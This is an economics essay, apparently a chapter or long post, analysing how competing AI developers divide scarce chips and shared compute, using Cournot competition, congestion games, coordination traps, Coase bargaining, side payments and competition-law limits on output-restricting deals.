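Suppose two firms each pay q²/2 to make q units, and the price is 12 minus total output. The threshold is 5.6 units of capacity. At or below it, each firm gets half the capacity and uses it all. Slightly above it, one firm gets 2 units, and the other gets the rest but uses only 3.33. Total output falls from 5.6 to 5.33 units, and total welfare from 43.7 to 42.2, even though capacity has increased.

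Eső and colleagues mention large British petrol companies that bought up filling stations and filled the underground tanks with concrete. It would be much harder to tell why a developer was leaving AI chips idle. It might keep spare servers to raise prices, but it might also keep them for a surge in demand or a training run that starts next month. The surplus that brokers suspected in November fits either explanation. Developers also get chips more through private contracts than through a central auction, so the chips may not be divided in the way that maximizes the developers' joint profit. The 2005 draft conjectures that such contracts could be better for consumers, because a central auction tends to produce the division that is most profitable for the firms.

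*Cost Manipulation Games in Oligopoly, with Costs of Manipulating* finds that the optimal division of resources within a Cournot industry is often unequal, even when the firms start out identical. *Asset Ownership and Market Structure in Oligopoly* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1990) studies the sale of capital goods from one Cournot competitor to another, which is the closest standard model of one developer selling chips to a rival.

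### Models of competing AI providers

Several recent models include computing limits, though most have developers choosing prices. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model a few providers that sell tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Each provider's GPUs have a maximum throughput, and its costs climb steeply as it approaches that limit. Its best price per token is

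p = c₀ + κ/(1 − Q/Q̄) + 1/(1 − s),

where c₀ is the basic running cost, Q is the provider's output, Q̄ is its maximum throughput, κ sets the size of the congestion cost, and s is the provider's market share. The middle term is 2κ when the GPUs are half busy and 10κ when they are 90 percent busy. The last term is the markup from market power. It is 1.5 with three equal providers and 1.125 with nine, and it never falls below 1, because users differ in which model they prefer.

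Each provider in this model has its own GPUs and bears the effects of crowding them, so the overuse found in a shared pool doesn't arise. When providers set prices, they compete only for shares of a fixed total demand, so the formula can't show whether users get too little service overall. All providers have the same throughput limit, and no chips move between providers.

In *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (2025), users choose among providers by price, transmission delay and congestion, and one provider sets its price anticipating those choices. A provider with little capacity can become slow and lose customers even if it doesn't raise its price. The model again gives each provider its own capacity at the start and includes no way for that capacity to move to a rival.

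*Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) studies idle capacity within a single provider of inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Providers build enough capacity for the busiest hours of interactive use and sell what is left over at other times, often at a fixed discount. In the paper's model, the best spot price for work that can wait is midway between the interactive price and the effective cost of the capacity. Even if spare chips cost almost nothing to run, the spot price is about half the interactive price, so some customers who would cover the cost go unserved and some chips can stay idle. The paper leaves competition between providers for later work.

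In the Cournot model in Tsoy (2026), *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, several firms build competing products on one provider's language model. A firm's profit rises when its rivals' costs rise, and the effect is stronger when their products are more alike. The model has no chip limit, since the provider can serve any number of tokens at a constant cost per token. But by analogy, a developer may want to keep chips from a close rival even when it would earn little by using them itself.

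*The Power Game* (2026), an unsigned draft, comes nearest to modeling two rivals that divide a fixed stock of computing power. Two laboratories use part of the stock to train models, and the rest serves households that spend a constant amount on AI. The rent on computing power is that spending divided by the computing power left after training. Compared with no training, the rent is twice as high if training takes half the stock and ten times as high if it takes 90 percent. Both laboratories turn computing power into progress at the same rate, so the model can't show chips staying with a less productive developer. The laboratories are also rewarded for being ahead in capability, whereas Cournot firms are paid for what they sell.

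*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) includes a version with two AI developers, but their constraint is energy rather than chips. In *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), providers choose how much computation to spend on each query. Neither model has rivals with different output per chip divide a fixed stock of accelerators and then compete in quantities. There seems to be no published Cournot model of this kind for accelerators, so the six-chip example relies on general theory about scarce inputs.

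### Quantities or prices

AI developers post prices per million tokens, whereas in Cournot's model the firms' combined output is auctioned off. Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that firms compete by setting prices. If two firms sell the same product and buyers go to the cheaper one, each firm has a reason to undercut the other until the price equals cost. Abolhassani and colleagues suggest that Bertrand's model suits phones and laptops, while Cournot's suits oil, gas and electricity.

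Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, show that price competition can produce the same outcome as quantity competition. In their model, two firms build capacity, see what the other has built, and then set prices. A firm can't sell more than its capacity, so undercutting attracts customers it can't serve. Under mild assumptions about demand, the only equilibrium outcome is for each firm to build the Cournot quantity and charge the Cournot price.

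The developers here get their capacity from the six chips instead of building it, but the same paper also covers fixed capacities. Kreps and Scheinkman prove that both firms charge the price that just sells all their capacity if neither has more than it would choose to sell in Cournot competition against the other's full capacity. With A = 30, developer 1 would choose to sell 13.5 units and developer 2 would choose 12, far above their capacities of 6 and 3. Both therefore charge 21, and every figure for A = 30 still holds.

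With A = 12 the condition fails, since developer 1 can make 6 units but would choose to sell only 4.5. No pair of fixed prices is stable, so both developers randomise their prices between 3.375 and 4.5. Developer 1 earns 20.25 on average, the same as when it chooses a quantity, while developer 2 earns about 10.1 instead of 13.5. Some capacity still goes unused. These results depend on an assumption about which customers the lower-priced developer serves when it can't serve everyone, and Kreps and Scheinkman warn that this assumption matters.

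The order of decisions, capacity before prices, seems right for AI. Dana and Williams point out that airlines and hotels choose capacity long before they set prices. Developers that sign four- or five-year chip contracts do the same. But developers also compete for chips, and this can change the result. Hamilton, Bontems and Lepore (2013) find that when firms compete both to buy inputs and to sell products, outcomes range from Bertrand's to Cournot's, depending on which rivalry is stronger.

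Electricity markets offer a precedent. Power producers bid both prices and quantities, but Como, Fagnani and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibria in Network-Constrained Markets with a System Operator*, defend Cournot models, in which producers choose only quantities, as well suited to studying how limited network capacity is allocated. More realistic bidding models are much harder to solve when the network has limits, and earlier work found that the two kinds of model explain the market about equally well.

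### Identical products and equal chips

The six-chip example uses a single price for both developers' services, which requires users to see them as interchangeable. Evidence on this is mixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) lists older models that differed greatly in quality and whose prices ranged from $0.15 to $15 per million tokens. But Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* describes leading models as commodities, drawing on the investor Mary Meeker's 2025 argument that their capabilities were converging and that competitors quickly copied new features. Both can be true, because expensive models may be close substitutes for each other but not for cheap ones.

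We can use Tsoy's form of demand to check how much the similarity of the developers' services matters. Let each developer's price be 30 minus its own output minus γ times its rival's output. The services are identical when γ = 1 and unrelated when γ = 0. Moving every chip to developer 1 then raises total welfare by 58.5 when the services are identical, by 49.5 when γ is one half, and by 40.5 when they are unrelated. With unrelated services, however, the developers no longer benefit from the move. Their joint payoff falls from 225 to 216 because they lose a separate source of revenue.

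It is harder to say how much developers differ in output per chip. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes an auction in which providers bid to answer queries, and the cheapest one that meets a quality standard earns roughly the difference between its own cost and the next lowest. In the paper's experiments this margin ranged from 10 to 71 percent, depending on the task and the standard, so providers of acceptable quality can have very different costs. Some of that difference may come from electricity prices or model size, which makes it only indirect evidence about output per chip. A single developer's output per chip also varies. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* emphasises that a fleet's capacity depends on how quickly users need answers.

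### Is capacity fixed?

The world's stock of accelerators is nearly fixed over a few months, but less so over a few years. According to SemiAnalysis figures cited in Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*, AI accelerators made up 9 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2025 and were on course to make up 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. Once they make up nearly all of it, further growth will depend on new plants or better chips.

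A single developer can expand faster than the world's total AI computing power by taking capacity that would otherwise have gone to someone else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of that total, and OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore been able to expand in this way. Capacity can even come from a direct competitor. SpaceX has a deal to supply computing power to Anthropic, and ProMarket discusses the deal as a possible threat to competition.

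The six-chip example's assumption of a fixed total is therefore easier to justify than its assumption that each developer's share is fixed. Over a few weeks, contracts and the time needed to set up large clusters keep most chips where they are. Over a year or two, many chips could move, and a less productive developer would keep its chips only if it outbid the others or if the terms of a transfer would leave one side worse off.

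## When can no single developer correct the loss?

In the six-chip example, developer 2 would lose revenue with every chip it gave up, so it keeps them all. People often describe such a situation by saying that no single developer can correct the loss, but that can mean three different things:

- *Equilibrium*: no developer gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.
- *Costly restraint*: a developer acting alone could raise the joint payoff, but would lose by doing so.
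- *Coordination trap*: a better allocation exists, but no change by one developer alone raises even the joint payoff.

An equilibrium can be free of loss, because the best allocation can itself be an equilibrium. The other two situations, costly restraint and a trap, need different remedies. Costly restraint requires only one developer to change its choice, so changing that developer's incentives is enough. In a trap, at least two developers must change their choices.

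### Costly restraint

In equilibrium, A and B each run a load of 4 on the shared pool. The table shows what happens, in millions of dollars a month, if A cuts back.

| A's load | B's load | Value of each unit | A earns | B earns | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 4.5 (B reacts) | 4.5 | 13.5 | 20.25 | 33.75 |

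If A cuts its load from 4 to 3, it loses 1 and B gains 4. A could recover the whole efficiency loss alone by cutting to 2, but B would get all the benefit and A would be 4 worse off. These figures assume that B keeps its load fixed. B would instead increase its own load by half of A's cut, which would increase A's loss and shrink the joint gain.

The example with six chips is similar. If developer 2 handed over one chip, joint revenue would rise from 189 to 200, but developer 2 would earn less.

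Restraint by some users can also increase congestion when jobs can take several routes through a network. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies traffic in which some users minimise total delay and the rest minimise their own. In the worst networks, this mixture causes more congestion than if everyone were selfish, and the harm peaks when half the traffic is altruistic. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) considers a simpler setting, in which each job uses one pool, can choose any pool, and faces delays that rise linearly. There the price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2α)/(3 − α), where α is the altruistic share. This bound falls from 1.33 with no altruists to 1.2 with half and 1 when everyone is altruistic. A company whose teams share a few interchangeable clusters could therefore gain from asking even some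 teams to minimise total delay.

### A coordination trap with two chip types

Suppose two developers each choose between a block of GPUs and a block of TPUs. Developer 1 gets 5 from the GPUs or 3 from the TPUs, and developer 2 gets 3 from the GPUs or 2 from the TPUs. If both choose the same type, each gets half its usual value. The table gives developer 1's payoff first, with the total in brackets.

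| | Developer 2 on GPUs | Developer 2 on TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 on GPUs** | 2.5, 1.5 (4) | 5, 2 (7) |
| **Developer 1 on TPUs** | 3, 3 (6) | 1.5, 1 (2.5) |

When developer 1 uses TPUs and developer 2 uses GPUs, the total is 6. It falls to 4 if only developer 1 switches chips, and to 2.5 if only developer 2 does. Only a swap raises the total, to 7, but developer 2 would lose 1 and so would want compensation.

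Even if both developers cared only about the total, neither would move alone, because that would lower it. A toll equal to the harm done to the other developer would fail for the same reason.

The trap depends on the developers being different, because a swap between identical developers changes nothing. It also depends on how much sharing costs:

| Value kept when sharing | Where the developers end up | Total | Could one developer raise the total? |
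|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Possibly stuck, with 1 on TPUs and 2 on GPUs | 6 | No |
| 65% | 1 on GPUs, 2 on TPUs | 7 | No, this is the best allocation |
| 70% | Both on GPUs | 5.6 | Yes, to 7, if developer 2 gives up 0.1 |
| 90% | Both on GPUs | 7.2 | No, this is the best allocation |

At 65 percent, developer 1 leaves the TPUs because 3.25 is more than 3, and developer 2 then leaves the GPUs because 2 is more than 1.95. At 70 percent, developer 2 prefers to stay and crowd the GPUs, so the problem is costly restraint again. A modest improvement in how well chips can be shared may therefore replace one problem with another, and here the total gets worse before it improves.

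Results on congestion games support the point about goodwill. Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, note that the worst-case ratio for linear delays rises from 2.5 with selfish users to 3 if each user instead minimises everyone's total delay. Even the best objective a designer could give each user lowers the ratio only to about 2.012. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) helps explain the rise. When users weigh others' delays as heavily as their own, the best allocation is always an equilibrium, but bad equilibria can also exist, and the worst of them is worse than with selfish users.

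Ferguson and colleagues study a remedy in which users choose together. An allocation is a *k-strong equilibrium* if no group of up to k users can improve on it. Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023) point out in an earlier paper, *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games*, that when everyone shares one objective, k = 1 gives an ordinary equilibrium and k equal to the number of users guarantees the best allocation. Larger groups take more work to coordinate. With m options per user, each extra member multiplies their bound on the number of comparisons by m/(m − 1), so the bound doubles when there are two options. Choosing together suits a scheduler inside one company, where teams can be told to share an objective, but rival developers have no shared objective.

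### Moving first, merging and dealing repeatedly

Developer 1 can prevent the trap by moving first. If it signs a long contract for the GPUs before developer 2 chooses, developer 2 can get 1.5 on the GPUs or 2 on the TPUs. Developer 2 therefore takes the TPUs, and the total is 7. If developer 2 signs first instead, it takes the GPUs and the total is 6.

Developer 1 might also try to escape this allocation later by moving onto the crowded GPUs, accepting 2.5 a month instead of 3, and waiting for developer 2 to leave. Developer 2 would gain 0.5 a month by leaving, but it might stay if it expected developer 1 to give up.

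On the shared pool, letting one developer move first lowers the joint payoff from 32 to 27. If A can commit to a load before B chooses, A picks 6 and B responds with 3, so A earns 18 and B earns 9. A would then lower its load if it could, since its best reply to 3 is 4.5. *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (2022) notes that the outcome of sequential play need not be an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Early commitments to chips can therefore help sort developers onto the right hardware, but they can also let one developer take too much of a common pool.

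A dominant user reduces the overuse because it bears most of the delay it causes. If B can run only 1 unit, A chooses to run 5.5 units and the joint payoff is 35.75, almost the maximum of 36. This works only while B cannot expand, so being the largest user today is not enough.

A merger of A and B would remove both problems, since the merged firm would choose a load of 6 on the shared pool and the right chip for each of its teams. A merger of only some developers is less attractive. With three developers on the shared pool, each runs 3 units and earns 9. If two of them merge, the merged firm and the outsider each run 4 units and earn 16. The merging pair's income falls from 18 to 16, while the outsider's rises from 9 to 16. Like a single developer that holds back, the pair loses income by cutting its load, in this case from 6 to 4. *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds,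 1983) showed that some Cournot mergers reduce the merging firms' joint profits because outsiders expand. With ten developers on the pool, a merger would pay only if at least nine took part. In a product market, merging also raises the price that users pay.

Merging players can also leave a game without an equilibrium. Rosenthal's guarantee that one exists typically fails when some players act as one, a problem that *Equilibrium and Potential in Coalitional Congestion Games* (2011) studies.

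Developers that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain restraint without merging. Suppose A and B each hold at 3 units, and both go back to 4 for good if either breaks the arrangement. A developer that breaks it earns 20.25 instead of 18 for one month, then 16 instead of 18 in every later month. Each developer therefore sticks to the arrangement if a dollar next month is worth at least 53 cents to it today. With ten developers the threshold is 75 cents, which nearly any firm would still meet.

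Monitoring is the harder part. Two developers can each infer from the delay on the pool what the other is running, but ten can infer only that someone cheated, not who. An agreement among rivals to hold back capacity may also be a cartel if the same chips serve competing products. Repetition helps less with the trap, because taking turns on the GPUs would give developer 2 an average of 2.5, less than the 3 it already has.

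### Developers who move together

An allocation is a *strong equilibrium* if no coalition can change its members' choices so that every member gains. The shared-pool equilibrium is not strong, because A and B would both gain if they cut to 3 together. However, each would then expand again.

The ordering game from the beginning has the same difficulty. It is a prisoner's dilemma, and Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) prove in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* that the prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium. They propose choosing the arrangement that minimises the average gain available to any coalition. In the ordering game, when both developers order extra, they can gain 3 each by holding back together, and when both hold back, either can gain 2 by ordering extra alone. A lottery in which both hold back 60 percent of the time and both order extra 40 percent of the time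 cuts the largest gain to 1.2. Someone would have to run the lottery, and the developers would still be tempted to ignore it.

The inefficient allocation, with developer 1 on TPUs and developer 2 on GPUs, is a strong equilibrium because developer 2 would lose from a swap. It stops being stable if the two can divide the gain from swapping between them, as Liu and colleagues assume coalitions can.

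Agreements without payments are useless in a wider class of cases. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) cites a result that if each user picks one resource and its value falls as more users pick it, every equilibrium without randomising is already strong, meaning that no group of users can all gain by switching together. In the example of ten jobs on the fast pool, each job waits 10 minutes. If five of them moved to the slow pool, total waiting would fall from 100 minutes to 75, but those five would still wait 10 minutes each, so they have no reason to move without payment.

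When coalition members can share their gains, the worst-case loss depends on how large coalitions can be. *The Quality of Equilibria for Set Packing Games* (2017) studies players who claim sets of items that can't overlap, as when machines claim jobs. If no coalition of up to k of the n players can raise its total value, the price of anarchy is 1 + (n − k)/(n − 1). With ten players, the price of anarchy is 2 when they act alone, 1.89 when pairs can collude, 1.56 when groups of five can, and 1 when all ten can. Deals between pairs of developers might therefore recover only a little of the worst possible loss.

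A coalition can also gain at others' expense. *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong* (Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski, 2025) simulates 15 vehicles choosing between two routes with adaptive traffic lights. With all 15 on the same route, none could arrive sooner by switching alone, but three self-driving cars could arrive sooner by switching together, because the lights then adjusted in their favour. The other drivers took longer, and total travel time rose. If a cloud provider adjusts its capacity to demand, several customers could gain in the same way by moving their jobs at once.

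Some developers may be able to gain by jointly departing from even the best allocation. In Max-k-Cut games, players on a network choose among k colours and want to differ from their neighbours, much as developers might want to avoid the clusters used by whoever slows them down most. Gogoi (2026), in *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games*, disproves the conjecture that no coalition can gain by changing an optimal colouring. For every k of 3 or more, some network has an optimal colouring that a coalition can change so that all its members gain and outsiders lose exactly as much in total. No coalition can do this if each player has at most 2k − 1 neighbours. With three clusters, that means each developer has at most five rivals that slow it down.

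The results are more reassuring for identical clusters. Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2020) show in *On Singleton Congestion Games with Resilience Against Collusion* that if each user picks the least crowded cluster it can reach, at least one allocation is stable, meaning that no single user, no alliance fixed in advance, and no coalition of all users can gain by switching clusters.

### How fragile are the worst equilibria?

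Users may have little reason to stay in an equilibrium that reaches the worst-case ratio of 2.5. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, measure how strong that reason is with a *stability margin*. The margin is the sum of the extra costs each user would face by switching alone to its part in the best allocation, divided by the total cost at the equilibrium. A margin of 0 means that every user is indifferent between staying and switching.

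They prove that in any game that reaches the worst-case ratio for its class, the margin is 0. In the earlier example with three clusters and three storage systems, a developer that switches back alone neither gains nor loses, but once one does, the other two gain by following, and everyone's delay falls from 5 to 2.

The upper bound on the price of anarchy falls as the margin S rises. Hill and colleagues improve on an older bound, λ/(1 − μ + S), where λ and μ depend on how delay rises with load. For linear delays, λ is usually 5/3 and μ is usually 1/3, so the older bound is 2.5 at S = 0, about 1.43 at S = 0.5, and 1 at S = 1. Their method computes a bound by linear programming and also covers games with tolls. They have not shown that this bound is the lowest possible.

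Hill and colleagues infer that the worst cases need fine-tuning and are probably rare. If developers have a fixed amount of work and choose only where to run it, a cloud provider might dislodge a very bad allocation with a small nudge. A moderately bad allocation can be quite hard to dislodge. In the two-chip trap, where the price of anarchy is only 7/6, developer 1 would lose 0.5 by switching alone and developer 2 would lose 2, so the equivalent margin for payoffs is 2.5/6, or 0.42.

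Like the standard bounds, the theorem doesn't cover overuse of the shared pool, where developers choose how much to run. The equivalent margin there is the share of its payoff that a developer would give up if it alone cut its load to the efficient level. With n developers, this share is ((n − 1)/(2n))². It grows with the efficiency loss, rising from 0.06 with two developers to 0.20 with ten, while the price of anarchy rises from 1.125 to 3.025.

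### Developers with unequal access

The analysis so far has assumed that every developer has the same right to use the chips. In practice, some customers reserve capacity and others rely on spot rentals. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Resource Allocation under Institutional Asymmetry* (Castaño-Yepes, Herrera and Parra-Domínguez, 2026) models two players who each choose a set of resources within a capacity limit. The model is general and not calibrated to chips, but its terms fit a shared cluster fairly well.

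A resource is worth p to a player that has it alone. If both choose it, they lose a fraction λ of its value to competition and split the rest, with a share α going to the player without priority. The priority player also gets a benefit β, and the other pays a cost γ, such as work lost to interruptions. Sharing is at least as good for the pair as leaving the resource to one player if β − γ ≥ λp. The player without priority stays if (1 − λ)αp ≥ γ. These conditions are different, so all four combinations can occur. For a cluster with p = 10, λ = 0.2 and α = 0.5:

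| Benefit β | Cost γ | Total if shared (10 if not) | Payoff without priority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 | Sharing is better and lasts |
| 8 | 5 | 11 | −1 | Sharing is better, but the player leaves |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 | Sharing is worse, but lasts |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | −1 | Sharing is worse, and the player leaves |

When β and γ are both 1, the player without priority would raise the total by 2 by leaving but would itself lose 3, so this is costly restraint. When β is 8 and γ is 5, the player gains by leaving, but the total falls by 1. A provider that looked only at the total value of its priority rule would miss this difference, because the total depends on β − γ, while the player's decision to leave depends on γ.

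Castaño-Yepes and colleagues also vary the capacity limits in an example with five resources worth 18 in all. With a capacity of 7 each, the players have four equilibria without randomising, worth between 17.5 and 18. Raising both capacities to 10 leaves only one, worth 17.3, because the extra capacity lets the players compete for the same resources. The total also depends on which player has more capacity. If the player with priority over the most valuable resources has 10 and the other has 2, every equilibrium is worth 18, but with the capacities reversed the only equilibrium is worth 16.8.

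These losses are small, at most 7 percent when all five resources can be used, and they come from a single set of invented numbers. Still, the example shows that giving two developers larger chip budgets need not improve how they divide the chips, and that a budget may help more when the developer with priority access has it.

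## When do side payments between developers restore efficiency?

In the two-chip trap, developer 1 would gain 2 from a swap and developer 2 would lose 1. Developer 2 refuses because it gets nothing in return. A *side payment*, a transfer between developers that depends on what they do with capacity, can make the swap worthwhile for both. If developer 1 pays 1.5 for the swap, each ends up with 3.5 instead of 3. Any payment between 1 and 2 leaves both at least as well off as before.

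### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people will strike such bargains whenever bargaining costs nothing. In an example from *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), a farmer earns $2 a year from a field, after costs. A neighbour's cattle destroy $3 worth of the crop, and the neighbour has to pay for the damage. The neighbour would pay anything up to $3 for the field to stay empty, and the farmer would accept anything above $2. Their deal raises the total value of production by $1.

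Coase then supposed that the neighbour owes nothing for damage the herd does. If a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops, the farmer will pay the neighbour up to $3 to keep the herd at two. Adding the third steer therefore costs the neighbour $3 under either rule, because he either pays the farmer that amount in damages or gives up that amount from the farmer. The herd ends up the same size whoever holds the legal right, but the right determines who pays whom.

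When demand is strong (A = 30), developer 1 makes more from each chip, so a bargain moves all six chips to developer 1 whoever owns them at the start. If developer 2 starts with three chips, developer 1 pays between 63 and 90 for the three. If developer 2 starts with all six, developer 1 pays between 144 and 216 for the six.

Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, gives a modern version of the theorem: if agents are rational and transactions cost nothing, resources go to efficient uses however rights are initially distributed. Economists still disagree about the exact statement, and the theorem has no generally accepted formal proof. Medema points out that Coase considered costless bargaining a useful fiction and spent about two thirds of his own article on what happens when coordination is costly.

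A later part of Coase's article, excerpted in *Ronald Coase (1910-2013)*, lists some of those costs. Someone has to find a partner, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. In the two-chip trap, the swap isn't worth arranging if all this costs more than 1.

The argument also depends on clear rights. A developer that leases a cluster has something definite to sell, if the lease allows the sale. A developer that pays a flat fee for a shared pool can offer only a promise to hold back, and it may be tempted to exaggerate how much it would otherwise run. Coase noticed that a cattle owner might enlarge the herd to get a bigger payment for shrinking it, but thought this wouldn't affect the long-run outcome. A developer on the shared pool loses little by inflating its use in this way. If A runs 5 units instead of 4, it loses 1 while B loses 4.

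For side payments to restore efficiency in chip allocation, courts must also be able to enforce the contract, each side must know roughly what the chips are worth to the other, and everyone affected must take part.

### Selling chips when demand is strong or weak

A chip sale affects the users of AI services, but they don't take part in it. The table shows what happens if developer 1 buys all three of developer 2's chips and then sells the amount of service that earns it the most. As before, A measures the strength of demand.

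| Demand (A) | Acceptable payment | Joint revenue before → after | Total welfare before → after | Total welfare if developer 1 ran all six chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63 to 90 | 189 → 216 | 229.5 → 288 | 288 |
| 21 | 36 to 38.25 | 108 → 110.25 | 148.5 → 165.4 | 180 |
| 18 | exactly 27 | 81 → 81 | 121.5 → 121.5 | 144 |
| 15 | 18 to 20.25 | 54 → 56.25 | 94.5 → 84.4 | 108 |

At A = 30 the bargain works as Coase's argument predicts, and users gain too. The developers can also trade the chips one at a time. The first chip is worth 34 to developer 1 and 23 to developer 2, and the last is worth 26 and 19, so both developers can gain from every trade.

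At A = 18, the developers have nothing to gain from a side payment. Developer 1 would become a monopolist and sell 9 units, the same as the two developers sell now, leaving a quarter of its capacity idle. Running every chip would raise total welfare to 144, but the developers' revenue would fall from 81 to 72. Users would gain 31.5 from the extra output, far more than the developers would lose. If bargaining were frictionless, as in Coase's argument, users would pay the developers to run the idle chips. In practice, millions of people can't easily negotiate a contract, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

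At A = 15, the developers gain by cutting output. They currently sell 9 units, but their joint revenue is highest at 7.5. They can reach that level without moving any chips if developer 1 pays developer 2 to leave half of its capacity idle. This lowers developer 2's revenue by 6.75 and raises developer 1's by 9, so any payment between those figures leaves both better off. Joint revenue rises from 54 to 56.25, while total welfare falls from 94.5 to about 84.4.

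### The competition-law problem

Competition law in the United States, the European Union and many other places prohibits rivals from agreeing to restrict output. A contract that pays a rival to keep chips idle would be hard to defend if the two companies sell similar services. Yet a payment to reduce load on a crowded pool can benefit everyone, and the two contracts might look almost identical because each pays a rival to use fewer chip-hours.

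A competition authority cannot tell which kind of contract it is from the developers' own gain. The sale in the table raises their joint revenue by 2.25 at both A = 21 and A = 15. But at A = 21, output rises from 9 to 10.5 units and total welfare goes up by about 17, while at A = 15, output falls to 7.5 units and total welfare drops by about 10. The authority would need to know what happens to the amount and speed of service that users get.

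Side payments can support a cartel. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, consider two firms that sell the same product at the same cost, with all customers going to the cheaper one. Normally each firm undercuts the other until neither makes a profit. But if each firm promises to pay its rival half of the monopoly profit if it undercuts while the rival keeps to the monopoly price, undercutting gains nothing, so both can charge the monopoly price. Jackson and Wilkie note that this collusion is "efficient" only in terms of the firms' payoffs, and that society benefits when it fails.

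A rule that allowed payments for moving chips but banned payments for idling them would prevent only the most obvious problem, because at A = 15 developer 1 could still buy the chips and leave them idle. A contract could require the buyer to run every chip it acquires, but when A is 18 or less, the developers would lose revenue by signing it, so they might prefer no deal.

### Why the contract must bind both sides

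Suppose B pays A to cut its load on the shared pool from 4 to 3, but the contract doesn't limit B's own load. B then expands to 4.5, as it would if A had made the cut without being paid, and their joint payoff is 33.75 instead of the 36 they would get if both ran 3.

The contract could also hurt A. If A expects B to stay at 4, it will think cutting to 3 costs it only 1 and might accept a payment of 1.5. Once B expands, A earns 13.5 plus the payment, or 15, less than the 16 it had before. A would need at least 2.5 to break even, and B would pay up to its own gain of 4.25.

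If the contract limits both developers to 3 units, each earns 18 and no payment is needed. A contract that binds only A can reach the same total of 36, but only if B pays A between 16 and 20 to leave the pool. B then runs 6 units.

A contract can also set a price that both developers pay. If each agrees to pay the other 3 for every unit it runs, the payments act as a toll. Both then choose 3 units, so the payments cancel out.

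Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, prove a general version of this for games with smooth payoffs, including Cournot markets. A mediator who knows the payoffs can set transfers that add up to zero, make the best joint outcome an equilibrium and leave nobody worse off than before. At that outcome, participant i receives

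yᵢ = ηᵢ(W* − W₀) + uᵢ⁰ − uᵢ*,

where W₀ and W* are the joint payoffs before and after, uᵢ⁰ and uᵢ* are the participant's own payoffs before transfers, and ηᵢ is its share of the gain. A negative yᵢ is a payment. Applied to the chip swap with equal shares, the formula gives developer 2 0.5 × 1 + 3 − 2 = 1.5. If the mediator wants to favour one participant instead of maximising the joint payoff, it has less freedom with two participants than with three or more.

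Some deals need less enforcement than the pool does. After the chip swap, neither developer would gain by switching back alone, so the contract only needs to secure the payment. If developer 1 pays first, developer 2 can keep both the payment and the GPUs. If developer 2 gives up the GPUs first, developer 1 can take them and refuse to pay. Holding the payment in escrow until both have switched chips would prevent both problems.

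The harmful contract at A = 15 is also easy to enforce, because it has to bind only developer 2. Developer 1 is already running all its chips, so it can't expand when developer 2 cuts back.

### How freely offered payments can backfire

So far the developers have negotiated one agreement and either accepted or refused it. Jackson and Wilkie instead model players who can each make binding promises without the others' consent. Every player first announces what it will pay the others for each possible combination of choices. The players see all the promises and then choose. Contracts cost nothing, courts enforce them perfectly, and everyone knows everyone's payoffs.

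These are close to ideal conditions for Coase's argument, but the result can still be inefficient. Suppose the two developers are already on the right chips, with developer 1 on GPUs and developer 2 on TPUs, earning 5 and 2. Developer 2 now promises developer 1 a payment of 20 if both keep these chips. Developer 2 doesn't intend to pay, because the promise makes the TPUs so unattractive to it that it will choose the GPUs whatever developer 1 does. Developer 1's best response is to take the TPUs. Neither developer pays the other, and developer 2 earns 3 instead of 2, but total earnings fall from 7 to 6.

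Developer 1 can use the same tactic to keep the GPUs. It could secure 5 if it alone made promises, and developer 2 could secure 3 if it alone did. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with two players, an outcome can be stable only if each gets at least the amount it could secure this way. Those amounts add up to 8, but the best allocation is worth only 7. No pair of definite promises is therefore an equilibrium, although the developers might randomise over what they promise.

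The shared pool has the same problem. Jackson and Wilkie's Cournot example has the same payoffs when their demand parameter is 12. A can promise to pay B 5.76 to stay off the pool while A runs 7.2 units, and to pay B a ruinous sum if A runs any other amount. If B used the pool anyway, it could do no better than run 2.4 units worth 2.4 each, which also earns 5.76. B is therefore indifferent, and a slightly larger payment would make it prefer to accept. A then keeps about 28.8. But B could make the same offer to A, and for both to keep that much the pool would have to earn about 57.6, when it can earn at most 36.

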